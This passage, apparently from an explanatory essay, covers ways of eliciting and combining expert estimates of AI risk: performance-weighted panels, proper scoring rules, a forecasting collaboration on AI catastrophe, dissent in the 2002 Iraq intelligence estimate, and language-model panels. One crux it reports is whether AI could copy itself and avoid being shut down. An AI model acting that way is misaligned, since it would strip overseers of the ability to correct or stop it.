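| Careful expert | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The model multiplies this score by another for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles informativeness. Even if the overconfident expert's ranges were half as wide, the careful expert would get about 150 times the weight. Organisers often give no weight to experts below a minimum accuracy score.

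Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 530 experts, about three quarters of whom scored below 0.05. The researchers calculated performance weights from 80 percent of the test questions and checked them on the rest. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) had criticised earlier comparisons for using the same questions to calculate and check the weights, and this split answers that criticism. Performance weights had a better combined score for accuracy and informativeness than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

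Another test shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to check whether the differences between experts were just luck. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy would have beaten 95 percent of the shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

Performance weights help less when an organiser only wants one number. Averaging the experts' best guesses typically produced errors 65 percent larger than performance weights did, but combining their full ranges with equal weights reduced that gap to about 13 percent. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but combining their full ranges gave a figure close to 200 with or without performance weights.

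Ten or so test questions may also be too few to identify the best experts on a particular panel. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues found that seven experts could each receive all the weight or none of it, depending on which 13 of the questions set the weights. Cooke is also evaluating his own method, though he has published the data for others to check.

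### Where would the test questions for AI come from?

There is no list of past AI catastrophes on which to test a panel. An organiser could instead test experts on questions that will soon have answers, such as next month's results on a hacking benchmark or how many hospitals report ransomware attacks this quarter. But Hanea and colleagues note that little is known about how well experts' skill carries over to neighbouring subjects, let alone to unprecedented events. Ten questions about similar benchmarks also tell the organiser less than ten unrelated ones, because an expert who misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

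Finding suitable experts is also a problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants thought useful estimates require people who know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is developing, and that few people know both.

Performance weighting can also favour stakeholders. Employees of AI companies would probably do best on test questions about AI benchmarks, which would give them most of the weight in judging whether their employers' products are dangerous. They could answer the test questions honestly and still bias their answer about the risk. Weights that guard against poor judgement therefore offer little protection against a conflict of interest. For a contested AI risk, a panel would do better to publish the median as its main result and the weighted figure as a check.

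### What scoring can and can't do

A scoring rule is "proper" if experts get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The squared penalty common in forecasting tournaments is proper, but some reasonable-looking rules are not. The table compares the squared penalty with a penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, for an expert who believes an event has a 20 percent chance of happening.

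| Forecast | Expected penalty, plain difference | Expected penalty, squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The expert does best by reporting 0 if the penalty is the plain difference, and by answering honestly if it is the squared difference. In general, an expert who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a squared penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The expert can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

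A proper rule rewards honesty only if the expert cares about the score. At 5 percent interest, a $1,000 prize payable in 2100 is worth about $27 today, which is a weak incentive to resist pressure from an employer or a friend. A proper rule also fails to reward honesty on questions about extinction. Nobody will collect a prize if extinction happens, so the score matters only if humanity survives, and in that case the best forecast was 0 percent, whatever the expert believed.

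### An attempt to settle the disagreement

One way round this is to find short-term questions whose answers would change people's long-term estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

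Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

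The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. These changes were small, and the debate caused little of them. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the new attention that policymakers and the public gave AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

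They found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Part of the dispute was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

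The size of the gap doesn't show how much experts in general disagree, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had also referred some of the worried participants. But the project shows that eight weeks of serious discussion can do little to narrow such a gap. If a panel on this subject agreed after one weekend, readers should ask how it reached agreement.

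### Publish the dissent where people will read it

If members still disagree after the second round, the panel should publish their dissent. The US intelligence agencies included dissents in their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, but only in the classified version.

Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. But according to *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive nuclear programme. It considered the tubes much more likely to be for artillery rockets. Energy Department experts had found them poorly suited to centrifuges, and Iraq was buying very large numbers of them with unusually little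 secrecy.

This was a good dissent because it gave reasons that a reader could check. It appeared at the end of the key judgements, with a pointer in the first paragraph. The White House knew about the disagreement. National Journal (2006) reported that a one-page summary for President Bush included both departments' view of the tubes. CIA director George Tenet said that "alternative views were shared" with the administration (*How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, 2004).

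A week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) found that this version replaced the dissents with "most analysts" and left out the confidence levels. It also dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, so opinions read as facts. The CIA had removed some alarming claims too, so not every change made the estimate more alarming.

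The dissent therefore couldn't affect the public debate before the vote. Officials could also easily discount it. The phrase "most agencies" indicates only how many agencies agreed, and hides the fact that the Energy Department's technical experts disagreed with the majority about the tubes. The bureau had recorded no dissent on chemical and biological weapons, so a reader could accept its view and still think Iraq was dangerous. After the invasion, searches failed to find weapons of mass destruction. Nobody can know whether Congress would have voted differently if the dissent had been public.

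A panel can avoid part of this failure by printing each dissent beside the disputed claim in every version of the text, including the press release. It should say how many members dissent and let them write the sentence describing their view, without giving them a veto over what other members write.

Publishing the range of estimates matters for a similar reason. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a six-sided die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and a single figure would hide that uncertainty.

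### Panels of language models

Language models could make all this much cheaper. Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five personas, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and had them go through rounds of estimates and feedback. They first tested whether the panels could predict how well AI agents had done on three hacking benchmarks. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions were little better than noise.

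They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, by Murray and colleagues (2025), two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from AI. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by 5 points, and the Opus panel by 12.8. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but less close for counts, such as the number of attackers. In the ice-sheet study, their estimates for 2050 under high warming were roughly half the human median.

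Matching human experts doesn't show that a model is right, since the experts may be wrong and the model may have learned their opinions from published text. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini reproduced 95 percent of the conclusions of six published expert statements on health. That is useful for summarising what experts already think, but less so for assessing a risk on which they disagree.

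The personas add less variety than they seem to. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the personas differed by only 0.5 points. Agreement among five personas is therefore closer to one opinion than to five. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between models, not by the final spread.

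The company that trained a language model may gain or lose from the model's estimates of AI risk, even though the model has no financial stake of its own. The company also chooses the training data and which answers to reward. Opus gave higher estimates than GPT-5.1 in the malware study. This is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI skewed the answers, and it isn't clear whether high or low estimates would suit either company. High estimates might bring stricter rules, or they might help a company that sells itself as the safe choice. Speed and Metwally worked at Google when they did their study, so they were testing their employer's product.

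An organiser could check for such a bias by giving a model the same evidence several times and changing only the company's name, much as Crippa and Bayer did with governments' comments. Using models from several companies would also help, though models trained on similar text may share mistakes. For now, the safest use of models is probably to test questions before the human experts see them. The models' confusion over the ransom exposed an ambiguity that the organisers could have fixed quickly.

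### Eight panellists and one question

This example, with invented people and numbers, shows how the steps might fit together. A panel is asked, "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will a cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI agent force at least ten hospitals in one country to turn away emergency patients for a full day?" The organiser names in advance three investigators who will decide the answer from public incident reports. The organiser also announces that the panel's result will be the median of the second-round estimates.

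The eight panellists disclose their interests, read the same background file and send in private estimates. They then meet for two hours and estimate again.

| Panellist | Disclosed interest | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, AI company employee | Employer sells AI agents | 3% | 5% |
| B, computer scientist | None | 5% | 10% |
| C, official at a cyber agency | Agency's budget | 8% | 12% |
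| D, forecaster | None | 10% | 15% |
| E, insurance analyst | Employer sells cyber insurance | 15% | 20% |
| F, hospital IT manager | Employer wants security funding | 20% | 20% |
| G, security consultant | Employer sells defences | 35% | 35% |
| H, patient advocate | Group campaigns for AI rules | 60% | 25% |
| **Median** | | **12.5%** | **17.5%** |

During the discussion, H reread the question, stopped counting attacks in which criminals only used a chatbot to write emails, and lowered their estimate to 25 percent. F explained that dozens of hospitals often rely on the same supplier for patient records, so one break-in could close ten hospitals at once. Five panellists hadn't known this and raised their estimates. The gap between the highest and lowest answers fell from 57 points to 30, but the median also rose above 12.5 percent, where it would have stayed if everyone had merely moved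 towards the middle.

The panel publishes the table, the reasons and this statement:

> Our median estimate is 17.5 percent. Individual estimates range from 5 to 35 percent. A dissents because criminals who want a ransom usually avoid attacks that would bring a national police investigation. G dissents because AI agents have already managed similar break-ins in tests, and expects criminals to have equally good agents within a year.

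The panel has only eight members, so the table reveals who gave which answer, and panellists have to accept this before they join. In return, readers can check how much the panellists' interests affect the median. Without A the median would be 20 percent, without G it would be 15, and without both it would still be 17.5.

The panel also publishes a log of the comments it received on its draft. A health ministry asked the panel to remove the figure, saying it would frighten patients. The panel kept the figure and replied that this was not evidence about the probability. A hospital association sent data on how quickly hospitals can switch to paper records, and the panel replied that the background file already included them. If the data had been new and relevant, the organiser would have sent them to all eight panellists for another private round, because nobody may change the figure by editing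 the draft.

The investigators give their answer in early 2029. If no such attack has happened, A's squared penalty is 0.0025 and G's is 0.1225. That wouldn't show that A was the better judge, since an event with a 35 percent chance fails to happen about two times in three. After the panel has answered 50 such questions, the scores will begin to show who judges better.
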